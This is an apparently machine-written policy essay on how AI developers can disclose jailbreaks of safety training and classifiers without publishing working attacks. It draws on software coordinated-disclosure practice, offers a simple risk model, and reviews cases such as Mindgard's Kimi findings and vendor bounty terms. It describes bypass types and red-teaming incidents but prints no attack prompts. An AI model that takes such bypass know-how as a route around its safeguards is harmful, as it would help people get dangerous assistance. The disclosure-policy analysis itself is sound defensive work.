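# How AI developers can disclose that safety-training bypasses exist without publishing working attacks

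## What a safety-training bypass is, and why it differs from a software bug

AI developers train their models to decline requests for dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A safety-training bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model so that it helps anyway. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found every system it examined vulnerable to some form of bypass.

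A developer that learns of a bypass has to decide whom to tell and how much. Publishing the prompts would let anyone copy them. But if the developer says nothing, customers and governments keep relying on flawed protection, and rival developers, whose models may have the same flaw, don't hear about it. A middle option is an existence statement, in which the developer says publicly that a bypass exists but leaves out the means to reproduce it. Software companies have long disclosed bugs this way, under customs known as coordinated disclosure. AI developers have begun to borrow these customs, though they only partly suit bypasses.

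### Safety training, classifiers and the breadth of a bypass

A language model learns from an enormous body of text, and a model trained on a great deal of chemistry can produce a great deal of chemistry. Safety training comes afterwards. The developer trains the model further, on examples of dangerous requests and the responses it wants to them, until a refusal becomes by far the likeliest reply to a request of that kind. Most of the chemistry stays in the model. (Another approach, unlearning, aims to remove the dangerous knowledge itself.)

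A safety classifier is a separate AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks what it rates as dangerous. If the developer has also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, a harmful exchange has to get past both protections. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which distinguish changes to the model from tools outside it and say that neither is foolproof.

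A bypass of safety training creates a context in which a refusal is no longer the model's most likely reply, so the model answers. A bypass of a safety classifier makes the classifier rate a dangerous exchange as harmless and let it through. An attacker facing both has to beat both in the same exchange, so a prompt that defeats the model's training may still fail against the finished product.

Bypasses also differ in breadth. Suppose a publisher of detective novels runs a chatbot trained never to reveal the murderer. A narrow bypass would be a wording that makes the chatbot name the murderer in one novel but no others. A universal bypass would be a technique that works for nearly any novel, which would mean that the publisher's protection as a whole has stopped working.

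Universal bypasses exist for the most capable models on the market. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of the two that found tens to hundreds of such bypasses in two out of four leading models. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments. But a narrow bypass that opens one very dangerous subject can do more harm than a universal one on a weak model. An alleged narrow bypass in cybersecurity led the US government to shut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

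### How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

People in software security have argued for years over what to do with a newly found flaw. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the main positions. The center has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Under "no disclosure", everyone who knows of the flaw keeps it private, sometimes because a contract requires it. Under "full disclosure", the finder publishes everything at once, including a proof of concept (a working example of the attack), usually with less than a day's warning to the vendor.

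Full disclosure helps attackers before a patch exists. Secrecy lets the vendor do nothing, and it tends not to last. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* notes that finders with no responsible outlet often feel they must go public to make the vendor act. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately, both stay silent until an agreed date (the embargo), and they then publish together, usually without the proof of concept.

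In October 2000, Hernan (2000) announced on the Bugtraq mailing list, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, that CERT/CC would publish reported flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changing an established standard. Government Technology reported at the time that CERT/CC would continue to withhold exploits. The software security field has thus disclosed unpatched flaws without attack code for a quarter of a century.

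A finder who cannot get an answer from a vendor, or who has to deal with many vendors at once, can take the report to CERT/CC. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because they are minor or it lacks the time. If it takes the case, it then contacts the vendor and plans a publication date. During the embargo, it helps develop and test a patch if the vendor needs help, and warns downstream vendors, whose own products contain the faulty component. The vendor and finder see a draft of the public notice a week or two before the date. If the vendor never replies, CERT/CC alerts the downstream vendors, sends a reminder and publishes anyway. The finder still owns the information throughout and may publish it alone at any time.

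The embargo and its deadline give the vendor time to prepare a patch and a reason to use that time. This arrangement makes most sense if a patch is on the way. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* warns that telling the public about a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available.

### What bypasses do to its assumptions

In *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman (2022) asked early on how far these customs apply to machine learning. Most of their examples come from image recognition, and some remain more relevant than others.

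A software bug is usually easier to reproduce than a safety-training bypass. A vendor who runs the right input on the right version of a program can normally see the bug. A chatbot's replies vary between attempts, so a bypass may work on one try and fail on another, and the finding is a success rate. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that machine-learning models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state, and that people expect them to make some mistakes. It gives the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one unwanted email in the inbox, but a simple procedure for getting mail past the filter is worth reporting. By the same reasoning, a method that produces harmful answers from a chatbot at a known rate is a bypass, while a single harmful answer may be an ordinary error.

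Verification is even harder because most commercial models run on the developer's own computers. Users cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer changes something and the old behaviour is gone, nobody outside can confirm that the bypass ever worked. The NCSC and AISI want disclosure programmes to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance through unique IDs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

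Cattell and colleagues propose replacing the software process with what they call coordinated flaw disclosure. A "flaw" is any unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope, which the developer must state in an extended model card, the document that describes a model and its limits. A finder submits sample inputs and outputs. The developer checks whether the samples show what the finder claims, and then whether the behaviour contradicts the card. If the developer rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the developer would never show the finder. The panel matters most when only the developer can confirm that a problem exists, as is usual with a hosted model.

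The proposal's weakness is that the developer writes the card and can declare known problems out of scope if it has no intention or ability to solve them within a year. A company could list bypasses as out of scope and then have no obligation to respond to anyone about them.

A software bug also usually belongs to one product, with a vendor who can change it. A bypass often affects several products and vendors. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that weaknesses in AI systems are generally independent of the particular model, so an attack found on one may well work on others. Before chatbots were widespread, CERT/CC issued a notice that all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, were open to deliberately misleading inputs. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* raises the question of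 whom it should have contacted. The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and there was no practical way to find out which products relied on it.

The difficulty is smaller for bypasses of leading chatbots, because only a handful of well-known companies build such models. Many more businesses build products on them, however. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* notes that one flaw may recur in dozens of products that share an underlying model. It also describes FLARE-AI, a new reporting tool that can pass reports to CERT/CC. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, concludes that universal bypasses are coordination problems and that a programme built for single-vendor bugs will mishandle them.

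The assumption from software security that fits AI models least well is that the vendor can patch the flaw. Lohn and Hoffman describe a competition to harden image classifiers against misleading inputs. The winning entry trained on more than a billion additional images, but attacks still worked more than half the time, and its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent. Defending against one kind of attack can also make a model more vulnerable to another. Retraining is expensive too. OpenAI once found a bug affecting GPT-3, an early language model, and decided that it did not justify an estimated $4.6 million for a new training run. Cattell and colleagues warn that a problem solved in one version can return in a later one, so they want developers to keep the original samples and rerun them periodically.

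If no fix is coming, it is hard to say when an embargo should end. Bieringer and colleagues call this an open question and suggest that organisations collect harmful prompts and share them in batches, which gives developers time to adapt and spreads the work of handling them. The British government, by contrast, does not disclose flaws in software products that are "vulnerable by design", because fixing one of many flaws brings no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman worry that applying the same reasoning to machine learning would leave a great many users unaware of the risk.

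Bieringer and colleagues argue that specialists already know virtually every model has potential weaknesses, so the useful information is which ones attackers exploit. A developer that announces its model "can be bypassed" therefore tells specialists nothing new unless it also says how broad the bypass is, how much harm it allows and whether it still works.

### Can developers fix bypasses quickly?

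Google excludes bypasses from its vulnerability disclosure programme and has said that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote this statement and dispute it. They say that developers can usually implement a fix once they hear of a bypass, and that some methods let a defender block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples.

There is good reason to believe developers who say they can fix individual bypasses quickly. A safety classifier is a separate system, so the developer can retrain it without changing the main model or paying for a training run like GPT-3's. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers is also hosted software, so customers don't have to install updates. CERT/CC finds that providers of hosted software can in most cases get a patch to most customers quickly.

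The essay's evidence also gives Google some support. If a model has hundreds of universal bypasses, closing one leaves an attacker many others, and the essay gives no measurements of how long a block lasts or how many variants it catches. Gleave's organisation works on this problem, which gives him first-hand knowledge and also an interest in more outside testing. Both sides are probably right about different things. Blocking a known technique can take just days, but making a model that no technique defeats is an unsolved research problem. Even if Google is right, that is a weak reason to turn reports away, since a developer cannot block a technique that nobody has told it about.

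This suggests setting separate embargoes for the bypass and the weakness behind it. For a specific bypass of a hosted model, a short embargo that ends when the block works is close to ordinary software practice. A fix for the general weakness might never come, so a fixed deadline like CERT/CC's makes more sense there. Models with published weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone can download and alter) are harder to handle because the developer cannot recall the copies. *Policy Pulse* notes that disclosure now has to account for modified versions that nobody controls.

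### Who needs to know, and what

Other developers need the most detail, and they need it first. They have to test whether the bypass works on their own models, which they can hardly do without the technique itself, and it helps them to know which defence worked. They can receive all of this privately. CERT/CC often briefs vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable, and this practice suits bypasses well because a developer may not know whether its models are vulnerable until it tests them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to exchange such data routinely through an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has already brokered.

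Governments mostly need to know what the bypass lets someone do that they could not do before, whether anyone has used it, and when the developer expects to close it. AISI can also use the technical detail, because its researchers look for bypasses themselves. AISI says in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is partly meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks. Officials without such a laboratory have little use for the prompts, and sharing the prompts with them adds to the risk of a leak.

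Businesses that build on a model need to know what kind of request bypasses its safety training and whether their version has the fix, so that they can decide whether to add their own checks, restrict what the model can access, or switch it off for some tasks. The consequences of a failure depend on how the model is used. Bieringer and colleagues compare a vision system that confuses red and green in a self-driving car with one that does so while sorting apples at a supermarket checkout. A business that has further trained a model on its own data also cannot assume that the developer's statement covers the result because, as Lohn and Hoffman note, each adapted copy may have its own weaknesses.

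Lohn and Hoffman go further and want disclosures to include working proofs of concept, so that security teams can test the systems they run. In 2022 they thought this was fairly safe because attacks on machine learning were brittle. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to fool a camera fails if a single frame catches it from the wrong angle. That reasoning does not hold for a universal bypass of a chatbot, which by definition works consistently across many requests. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Russian cybercriminals have used bypasses and that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use them. Customers do need to test their systems, but they could do so with less risk through a private test arranged with the developer.

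The public can do very little about any particular bypass, because people can't patch a model that someone else hosts. They can judge whether to believe a company's safety claims, but to do so they need to know that bypasses exist, how serious they are and how long they stay open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose regular figures for each model on the frequency and severity of bypasses and the time taken to fix them. These totals would barely help an attacker. A notice about one unfixed bypass reveals more, even if only that there is something to look for, and CERT/CC's warning about announcing problems without a remedy fully applies to it.

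## How much detail to reveal, and what each level gives attackers and defenders

A developer that knows of a bypass can keep silent, or it can disclose only that the bypass exists. It can add what type of weakness is involved and what the bypass lets someone do. It can also publish measurements and mitigations, such as how often the bypass works and which defence stopped it, or it can publish the working attack. Attackers and defenders both learn more with each step, but some details help one side far more than the other.

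### Five levels of detail

If the developer keeps silent, attackers learn nothing from it, although they may find the bypass on their own. Customers and governments carry on as before. Secrecy also carries a risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Information Hazards* (2011) that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. *Spycatcher*, which he calls a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A bypass that leaks after months of concealment could attract interest in the same way.

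Attackers learn from an existence statement that a search for a bypass would succeed. They could have guessed this, since AISI found a bypass in every system it examined. But the statement also draws attention to one model at one moment, which creates what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Attackers have countless ways to do harm and must choose where to look, so drawing attention to a potent idea can raise the risk even if the idea is already public. Customers learn that they shouldn't rely on refusals alone, but not which tasks they should worry about.

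Naming the attack class reveals more. Bostrom uses the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates a risk even without a detailed specification, because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest. An experienced attacker who knows the class has far fewer things to try. Knowing the class also lets other developers test their own models against it.

Developers can publish a bypass's effect without revealing its class. A statement that a bypass makes a model help with most requests to break into computer networks would let a bank decide whether to restrict its own use of that model. The statement would give no hint of the method, but attackers would learn from it that the model is worth their time. For an unfixed bypass, it is probably best to publish the effect and share the class privately. Developers need to be careful when proving the effect, because a screenshot of a model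 explaining how to make a chemical weapon may contain the instructions even though it reveals no technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs as well as full prompts.

Measurements and mitigations are most useful to people who build defences. Suppose a developer retrains its safety classifier and reports that a bypass's success rate fell from 80 percent to 2 percent. Other developers learn which defence to copy, and customers learn that the fix mostly works. Attackers learn what kind of defence they face and that repeated attempts might still succeed.

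Details of a defence can help people get round it. Researchers at the University of Washington saw this with Grover, a model they built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. When they kept only the articles that got past their detector, those articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, treat this as a reason not to make a detector freely available. By the same logic, a developer can fairly safely publish success rates and the general type of defence, but should keep the classifier and its training examples private.

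The working attack is what Bostrom calls a "data hazard", like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Defenders can use it to reproduce the bypass, test their own systems and check whether a fix holds, but attackers can also use it immediately.

Software researchers often publish attack code, and they have a reasonable argument for it. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says that its code usually exploits only one of several flaws needed for a full attack. Making the code usable would take an attacker substantial further work, and anyone capable of that work could usually have built something similar without the team's help. A working chatbot bypass may need no further work, because if it consists of prompts, a person with no technical training can paste them in.

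### Who can use the information

How much harm a publication does depends on which attackers needed it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

The more detail a disclosure gives, the more attackers it helps. A working attack helps even people with almost no skill. A description of the attack class helps only people who can turn it into a bypass and hadn't already thought of it. A statement that a bypass exists helps still fewer people, mainly capable attackers who would otherwise have spent their time on another model.

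To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask how many more people will work on a solution because of it, whether a good solution exists, and how hard the solution is to spread. These criteria favor publishing software flaws, because a vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and computers install it automatically. Flaws in building locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and by his own account there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing such a finding was normal.

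Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that the weaknesses AI exploits can be hard to fix. For example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and nobody can patch the way people recognise one another by voice. This reason only partly applies to bypasses. A developer can block a specific bypass of a hosted chatbot for every user at once, much like patching a software flaw. The general weakness behind it is harder to fix, and so is any bypass of a model with published weights.

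*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* approaches the same problem through game theory, with vendors, users and a hacker as the players. Disclosure here means releasing an update, which reveals the flaw to anyone who studies the update. The paper concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only if searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. Intuitively, secrecy protects users very little if the hacker can easily find another flaw. Flaws are evidently easy to find in some chatbots, since FAR.AI found that simple public techniques still defeat them. Secrecy is more useful for a model in which months of expert effort turn up only one bypass.

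### Deadlines and early notices

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a social planner who decides how long to protect a vendor from publication. The length of this period affects how quickly the vendor produces a patch and how good the patch is, so a body like CERT/CC can use it to influence vendors and reduce the total cost to society. Speed and quality also both matter when AI developers fix bypasses. A developer in a hurry could block the exact prompts in a report and leave close variants open.

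The experience of Google's Project Zero suggests that deadlines speed up fixes. For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team now publishes after 90 days, with up to 14 days' grace if a patch is nearly ready. Between February 2015 and July 2025, it had 1,927 reports under these terms. Vendors fixed 1,629 of the flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Still, one vendor's response time improved by 40 percent over seven years of reports on the same product, which is hard to attribute to chance.

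In July 2025 Project Zero added something very close to an existence statement, in a trial called Reporting Transparency (Willis 2025). About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details, attack code and anything else it believes would materially help someone find the flaw.

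The notices are meant for companies further down the supply chain. A chip maker may have a fix ready months before phone makers add it to their own updates. With an early notice, the phone makers know to ask about the fix. By default, Project Zero doesn't send them the full report privately, because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. AI developers who share bypasses with one another run the same risk, although far fewer companies would be involved.

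In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) welcomed the extra pressure on vendors but objected that the notices could easily cause unnecessary panic because they omit how severe a flaw is. He also objected that Google gains commercially if its announcements reduce confidence in competitors' products.

The public list of notices partly answers the second objection. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six flaws as unfixed past their deadline, five of them in Google's own products. Three of those had been open for more than seven months. The team is evidently willing to embarrass its employer, though Google still benefits when a competitor appears on the list. An AI company that announced a bypass in a rival's model would face the same suspicion, but a company describing a bypass in its own model has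 an incentive to understate the problem.

The case for disclosing severity is harder to dismiss, and severity matters more for AI models than for software. Willis says that the mere existence of software flaws is neither surprising nor alarming, which is a good defence of a notice that gives almost no detail. But a notice like that could be published about a leading chatbot in any week of the year, so a statement that an AI bypass exists needs to include at least the bypass's effect.

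Volunteers have a different complaint. Google's AI tool Big Sleep, whose reports fall under the same trial, found a flaw in FFmpeg, free video software that many large companies depend on. The flaw affected the decoding of the first 10 to 20 frames of a 1995 computer game. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, the maintainers asked whether trillion-dollar corporations should be using AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without supplying the fixes. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* says the policy requires flaws to be publicly disclosed within a week, which makes it sound harsher than it is, since the notice contains no details. But the public countdown still puts pressure on people who may have no time to respond. A small group that maintains a freely downloadable model could have the same problem, though OpenAI and Google can't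 claim it about their own models.

It's too early to say whether the notices work. The 57 reports from 2026 that Project Zero had closed by 3 November took a median of 42 days, but there is no comparison group of similar flaws without notices. The trial was also supposed to expose the delay before a fix protects users' devices, but for 46 of the 57 reports, the list gives the date when a fix first did so as "Unknown".

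### A simple model of the trade-off

Disclosing only that a bypass exists may make attackers search harder, but it may also make the developer fix the bypass sooner. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how these effects compare.

Suppose that attackers don't yet know the bypass and find it at a constant rate of r per month. A public statement multiplies this rate by m, because more people search or they search in a better place. The bypass stays open for T months. The chance that someone finds it before the fix is then

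1 − exp(−r m T)

with m equal to 1 if the developer keeps silent. The table takes r as 0.05 and assumes that a statement makes attackers one and a half times as likely to find the bypass in any given month.

| What happens to the fix | Chance of discovery under silence | Chance of discovery after a statement |
|---|---|---|
| A statement brings it forward from 6 months to 3 | 26% | 20% |
| A statement brings it forward from 6 months to 5 | 26% | 31% |
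| It takes about a week (0.25 months) either way | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| It doesn't arrive within 24 months either way | 70% | 83% |

The condition behind these results is short. Call the exposure under silence T₀ and the exposure after a statement T₁. Speaking lowers the chance of discovery only if r m T₁ is smaller than r T₀. Dividing both sides by r T₁ gives

m < T₀ / T₁

so the statement has to shorten the exposure by a larger factor than it speeds up the search. Halving the exposure gives a ratio of 2, which is comfortably above 1.5. Cutting it from 6 months to 5 gives only 1.2. If the statement doesn't change the date of the fix at all, the ratio is 1 and any extra interest from attackers makes things worse. The rate r drops out, so the developer doesn't need to know how good attackers are to begin with.

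The same test applies to each further detail. Suppose naming the attack class would raise m from 1.5 to 3. The developer would have to finish in a month and a half, rather than three months, to keep the risk the same. Other developers can learn the class privately, so publishing it is justified only if it brings help or pressure that private sharing wouldn't. The model doesn't apply to publishing a working attack, because attackers would have nothing left to discover.

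If a block will be ready in a week, the developer can wait and make the statement afterwards. The decision is harder when nobody knows how to fix the weakness. On these numbers, a statement then raises the chance of discovery from 70 to 83 percent without leading to an earlier fix.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only the chance of discovery, not the damage that follows. If customers who read the statement restrict what the AI system can do, and this reduces the damage from a discovery by about a sixth, that would offset the higher chance of discovery in the 24-month case. A company whose chatbot can issue refunds might manage this easily by requiring a human to approve them. But if the danger is that a stranger uses a public chatbot to plan an attack, the potential victims may not be customers, and they can do nothing with the warning. In that case only the developer can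 reduce the damage, for instance by limiting access to the chatbot, and it can do so without telling anyone why.

Interest in an announcement also fades. If a statement raised the search rate for only the first three of the 24 months, the chance of discovery would be 72 percent, two percentage points higher than if the developer had said nothing. A constant value of m therefore probably overstates the danger of a single announcement about a weakness that stays open for years. This would not apply to repeated announcements, which could renew interest.

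Attackers may already have the bypass. Project Zero justifies its disclosure deadlines partly by citing growing evidence that attackers find or buy many of the flaws its own researchers report. If criminals are already using a bypass, silence mostly keeps the information from defenders, so the case for disclosing that it exists is much stronger. An attacker also gains little from finding one bypass when a hundred others are open.

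A single decision also affects later ones. If developers never admit to unfixed bypasses, they have less reason to invest in fixing the next one. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, and they reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published anyway. This reasoning favours disclosure more than the arithmetic does, though how much more depends on whether public pressure can produce a fix. Public pressure has worked for software patches, where vendors knew how to fix the problem but were slow to act. It can't solve an open research problem, although it might attract more funding for the work.

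The biggest practical gap is the lack of a good estimate of m. Google Project Zero argues that it is close to 1 for a bare notice, since "I just reported a vulnerability in the Android media server" isn't materially useful to an attacker. Two software cases from October 2026 show that small disclosures can have very different results.

One case concerned flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The software developer Simon Willison recounts how, after a leak and an early announcement, a security firm called Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working against several targets. The video revealed only a few limited details, but it helped other people develop their own attack code faster, and copies kept circulating after the original was gone. Here m was clearly above 1. But the leak and the announcement came at about the same time, and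 a video of an attack in progress reveals more than a written statement, so we can't tell from this case what a statement alone would have done.

The other involved the same firm, Calif, which demonstrated a way past the protections on Apple's newest iPhones at a conference in Paris and published no technical details. (This is also called a jailbreak, but it means removing Apple's restrictions on a phone, not bypassing a chatbot's safety training.) Ten days later Apple released an update that fixed most of the flaws involved, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update*. Apple said it knew of no attacks using any of the 163 flaws that the update fixed. Apple may have been preparing the update before the demonstration, so the quick fix may not have been a response to it.

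### What people have released since 2019

Before chatbots were common, AI researchers argued about how much of their work to release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Another language model, Grover, was also released in stages. Its creators published the code immediately but at first gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, and released them openly several months later. Bypasses raise the same problem as these models. If the published description is enough for skilled people to rebuild a bypass, withholding the working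 version only delays attackers.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) publicly described an entire class of bypasses. Almost three years later, Willison (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with that class. He thought the company's work on safety classifiers, described in a post that January, was relevant. Publication let every developer study the problem, but attackers had the same description throughout. In the model's terms, this class has had a very long exposure, although individual techniques within it may have worked for much less time.

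HiddenLayer, a security company, publicly described a universal technique in 2025, which gave defenders something to test for and attackers something to try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a more restrained rule, that researchers could publicise their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the bypass or a reasonable embargo has run out. This would stop a company from keeping a finding secret indefinitely, but it doesn't specify whether a high-level account can name the attack class. If the embargo runs out with no fix, the safer reading is that researchers should publish the bypass's effect but not its class.

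In July 2026, the public learned of universal bypasses in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at roughly this level of detail. *Policy Pulse* reported that AISI had found them within hours and that they worked in cybersecurity. Knowing the model, the breadth of the bypasses and the subject where they work is enough for a company to reconsider how it uses the model.

The same month, a well-known pseudonymous researcher called Pliny said he had a universal bypass and was withholding it. The claim remains unverified. AISI also told the public about a universal bypass, but it is an official tester whose reputation would suffer if it were wrong. A defender who has only Pliny's word can't tell whether to restrict a model, look for a flaw or ignore him. If the bypass is real, he was still right to withhold the technique from the public, provided he gave it to the developers who could block it.

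## How reports reach developers, and what confidentiality terms forbid

A researcher who finds a bypass and keeps it from the public still has to report it to someone who can block it. The developer may have no channel for such reports, or may never answer. If the developer accepts the report, its confidentiality terms may forbid the researcher from telling anyone else, including governments, other developers and the public, even after the bypass is fixed.

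### Which companies accept reports of bypasses

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examines how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws. The University of Edinburgh researchers took the companies from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to avoid counting businesses that merely advertise AI. They searched bounty platforms, each company's website and the wider web for a disclosure policy, and found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36 percent. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and the rest accepted reports without paying.

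A company with a policy may still not accept reports of bypasses. Only 48 of the 264 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers found 11 mentions of bypasses in those 48 policies, and companies accepted bypasses as valid reports in only 3 of them. By comparison, companies accepted reports of unauthorised access to data in all 9 mentions, and reports of model copying in 9 out of 10.

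Eleven mentions is a small number, and the 36 percent overstates the problem for the models that matter most here. Among data science platforms, 68 percent had no channel, but only 8 percent of the companies that supply models lacked one. The study also stops in August 2025, when companies were changing their policies quickly. Piao and colleagues count seven that made AI-related changes in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. But a year after the study's cut-off, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) still excluded bypasses from their disclosure programmes.

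Google and Meta are among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues consider most supportive of AI reports, so they have evidently considered bypass reports and decided not to accept them. Google's policy gives as reasons that bypasses are difficult to fix completely and that a bypass only "impacts a user's own session". The second reason makes much less sense for dangerous knowledge than for web security, where a trick that changes only what the attacker sees on his own screen usually harms nobody. Someone who learns from a chat how to make a chemical weapon could use it to kill people outside that session.

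Other companies gave reasons for excluding AI flaws more generally. Meta objected that some can't be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI said that some "cannot be fixed directly". Yet OpenAI runs a bounty for bypasses that get a model to help with biological weapons, so it evidently finds some reports useful even without a direct fix.

Someone with a bypass for one of the excluded products has few options. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's reporting channels, which let a user press a thumbs-down button and label the answer unsafe, or fill in a form about unlawful content. Neither lets the user describe a method, and Google doesn't guarantee that it will act. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent it a universal bypass, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an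 automated reply. He and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to acknowledge such reports.

### Mindgard's emails to Moonshot

The Chinese developer Moonshot was also slow to respond to a report. Mindgard, an AI security testing company, found in July 2026 that two of Moonshot's Kimi models would give advice on biological weapons and assassinations once it had bypassed their safety training. According to bdnews24's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), which relays the BBC's reporting, Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again a week later. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September. By its account, Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked for comment that month, at least five weeks after the first email.

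Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside scrutiny and had begun an internal review. It also told Mindgard that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. That doesn't rebut the report, because a model can refuse nearly every plainly worded request and still help anyone who has the bypass. Mindgard's finding is also incomplete, because the researchers did not establish whether the models' advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*.

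Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor seven days to acknowledge a report. Mindgard normally publishes after 30 days, or later if the vendor is making progress, but the policy also mentions a 90-day deadline without explaining how it fits with the 30-day one. Mindgard waited 47 days for Moonshot before publishing. If a vendor doesn't respond to at least three attempts over 30 days or more, Mindgard may also bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The press accounts mention two emails to Moonshot and no coordinator. A message from CERT/CC might have got an answer before publication.

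After the 30 days, Mindgard by default publishes "reproduction guidance" and enough technical detail to demonstrate the flaw. This can be reasonable when a vendor is withholding an available patch, but it is risky for a model like Kimi. Kimi's weights are public, so a working attack would stay useful for as long as people kept their copies, and it is safer to publish only the attack's effect. Mindgard sensibly adapts the policy to AI by accepting a filter as a fix, though it may keep the case open if a simple variation on the original prompt still gets through.

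Mindgard had a similar experience with Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* recounts that Cursor responded publicly to an ordinary software flaw only after Mindgard published the details, more than six months after reporting it privately. Both accounts come from a company that benefits from the publicity, and prompt replies rarely make the news, so we can't infer from them how common silence is. But other researchers do learn from them that going public gets a reply.

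### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting bypasses. Both run bounties for bypasses that reveal how to make biological and similar weapons, and require participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Anthropic has two further channels that anyone can use. In the table, the conditions for OpenAI's bounty and Anthropic's cyber programme come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 description, and the other two rows come from Anthropic's own pages, dated March 2026. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have no comparable terms because they exclude bypasses.

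| Channel | Who may report | Payment | Telling other developers | Publishing after a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic's public biology form | Anyone | None mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone, with no agreement to sign | None | Allowed | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
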